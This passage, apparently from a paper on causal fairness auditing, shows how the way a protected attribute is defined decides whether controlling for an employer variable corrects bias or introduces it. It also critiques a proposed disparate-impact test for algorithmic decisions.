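| What A stands for | Role of the employer | Slope of −0.7 | Slope of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate's own belief | mediator | total effect | overcontrol bias of +0.2 |
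| Belief as perceived at the time of scoring | on a confounding path | confounding bias of −0.2 | total effect |
| A social position that includes the employer | part of the attribute | difference for the whole position | difference for the rest of the position |

In the second row, a candidate's actual belief shaped both their career and what the system now perceives, so the employer lies on a non-causal path between perception and score. Controlling for the employer is therefore necessary here, although it was a mistake in the first row. In the third row, the two slopes describe different things, so neither is a biased version of the other. Two auditors who disagree about whether to control for the employer may therefore agree on every fact and disagree only about how to define the attribute.

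These objections apply less to disparate impact claims, which require a change in the decision rule, which a company can make, and not in anyone's race or sex. Binkyte and colleagues propose testing whether the outcome would have been different if the company had not used the algorithm. However, they measure the difference by comparing the attribute's total effect on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's decisions. This comparison again relies on the disputed quantity, and it leaves out confounding.

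In the coin example, the 50% cutoff removed the total effect of conservatism, so by this measure the algorithm would appear to have ended a penalty. The measure would not reflect the much larger measured disparity, or the drop from 38% to 20% in the share of liberals selected.
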